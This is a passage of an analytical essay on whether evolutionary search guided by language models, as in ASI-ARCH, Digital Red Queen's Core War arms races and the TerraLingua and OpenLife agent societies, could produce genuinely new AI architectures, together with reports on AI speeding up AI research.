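The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, an existing human design. At 1.3 billion parameters, it beat GDN2 in language modelling, common-sense reasoning and retrieval with the same amount of training computation. The search allowed little beyond another variant like this, because it fixed the network's depth and width and the type of layer between the memory layers. When the copies of the model were not given different backgrounds, the search stopped improving early, apparently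 because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas.

### Programs that compete in Core War

These searches all had a fixed goal. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) instead studied an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a memory of 8,000 cells, and each is written to crash the others, for example by planting an instruction that stops any program that runs it. In each round, a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, writes and edits warriors to do as well as possible against the winners of all earlier rounds.

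The language model had little knowledge of the game. A warrior it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human-made warriors on average, and eight attempts together beat 22.1%. When the researchers ran a separate evolutionary search against each of 294 human-made warriors, the evolved warriors together beat 89.1% of them. Selection therefore produced much better results than the model did alone. But a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average, because each had adapted to one opponent.

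Warriors became better all-rounders when they had to face a growing list of earlier winners. Keeping ten past winners as opponents instead of one also reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Lehman and Stanley expect such cycles to be one way that arms races stall.

Kumar and colleagues ran 96 of these arms races, each from a different human-written warrior, to see whether they would produce similar warriors. They measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against 317 human-written warriors, and used a language model to compare the programs' text. Over successive rounds, the scores from different runs became more alike, but the code stayed as varied as before. The convergence was weak and did not appear in every run. At the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

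Part of the effect may come from the set-up. Each run adapts to a different opponent in the first round, but that opponent matters less as evolved warriors join the list. All the runs also use the same language model. Two warriors can beat the same opponents by different methods, so similar scores do not show that the programs work alike. The result fits the idea that competition favours similar abilities without determining the internal structure behind them. It gives little support to the stronger claim that evolved minds would share an architecture.

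### Societies of language-model agents

In *TerraLingua*, agents built on language models live on a grid, where they gather energy, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that remain after they die, for later agents to read and revise. Over time the agents developed rules for cooperation, divided up work and tried to govern themselves. Some texts gave rise to families of later versions. Outcomes differed between runs, and the researchers traced the differences to particular inventions and forms of organisation.

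Agents that can write have far more to build on than Tierra's programs had. But language models have learned about rules and governments from human text, so these agents did not have to invent them from nothing. The models' weights also stay fixed, so anything new has to accumulate in the texts the agents write. TerraLingua is evidence that a culture can develop among AI agents, but it cannot show that a new kind of mind would develop.

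In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the real internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a monthly budget, and running out of money counted as death. An agent's survival therefore depended on its own choices, which gave it some agency as Solé and colleagues define it, although people opened accounts for the agents and repaired failures. The agents adapted by rewriting their own instructions and changing strategy when money ran short, but they did not evolve, because the study didn't breed new agents from the more successful ones.

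### Cheaper search and faster research

Language models can greatly reduce the computation that evolutionary search needs. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used weaker models and needed millions. Each informed edit takes more computation than a random one, but this matters little when testing takes far more. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write 1,000 tokens. Training one of ASI-ARCH's small networks takes about 600 times as much, so writing better edits uses little computation compared with the training runs it saves.

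Using language models to propose mutations weakens the argument that evolution needs too much computation, but only for searches that start from existing AI. Cotra's estimate counts computation from the first neurons onward. A language model already encodes much of the knowledge people have written down, so a search guided by one skips most of that computation.

AI also now does much of the research that improves AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

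OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed about 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

Both reports support the claim that new AI systems could arrive quickly, but neither measures how different those systems would be from existing ones. Faster research could just as well produce better transformers.

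### The pull of existing designs

Random mutation can produce any possible edit, whereas a language model mostly proposes familiar edits and may almost never propose strange ones. If the right edit in the earlier example were so odd that the model proposed it only once in a million tries, random search would find it about 1,000 times sooner than the model would. A search could guard against this by making, say, one edit in ten at random, though that would help little if nearly all random edits break the program.

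People also add their own knowledge. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve users, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead the system to valid solutions.

A model that learns from human text can still discover things people don't know, as the 48-step method and the arrangement of 593 spheres show. In both cases, though, a computer can check a strange solution as easily as an ordinary one. A strange architecture, by contrast, has to compete with designs that people have refined for years, on chips and with training settings that suit those designs.

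The rules of the architecture searches made this harder. ASI-ARCH discarded any design whose error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to the later text it was meant to predict. That assumption is usually sensible, but the rule would also have discarded a real breakthrough. Part of each design's score was a language model's rating from 1 to 10, with Gated DeltaNet, a human design, defined as a 10. Liu and colleagues rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as GDN2, and trained the rest with the same optimiser settings. Each rule has a practical purpose, but together they favour small changes to familiar networks.

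### What would count as a departure

A departure from existing designs would be a kind of unit, wiring or learning procedure that nobody had described before, in a system that can solve a wide range of hard problems. A new combination of attention, gates and memory would not be enough, because people already use all of these. Removing the new mechanism should destroy most of the system's ability. Other researchers should be able to rebuild the system and get the same result.

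By late 2026, nobody had reported finding a new kind of mind with these searches. AlphaEvolve's 48-step method is new and anyone can check it, but it only does arithmetic. Companies may have made discoveries they have not published.

Researchers have hardly looked for a departure, so the lack of one is weak evidence that none is possible. ASI-ARCH and the search by Liu and colleagues both looked for better versions of one kind of layer and trained every candidate by gradient descent, so neither could have found a new way of learning.
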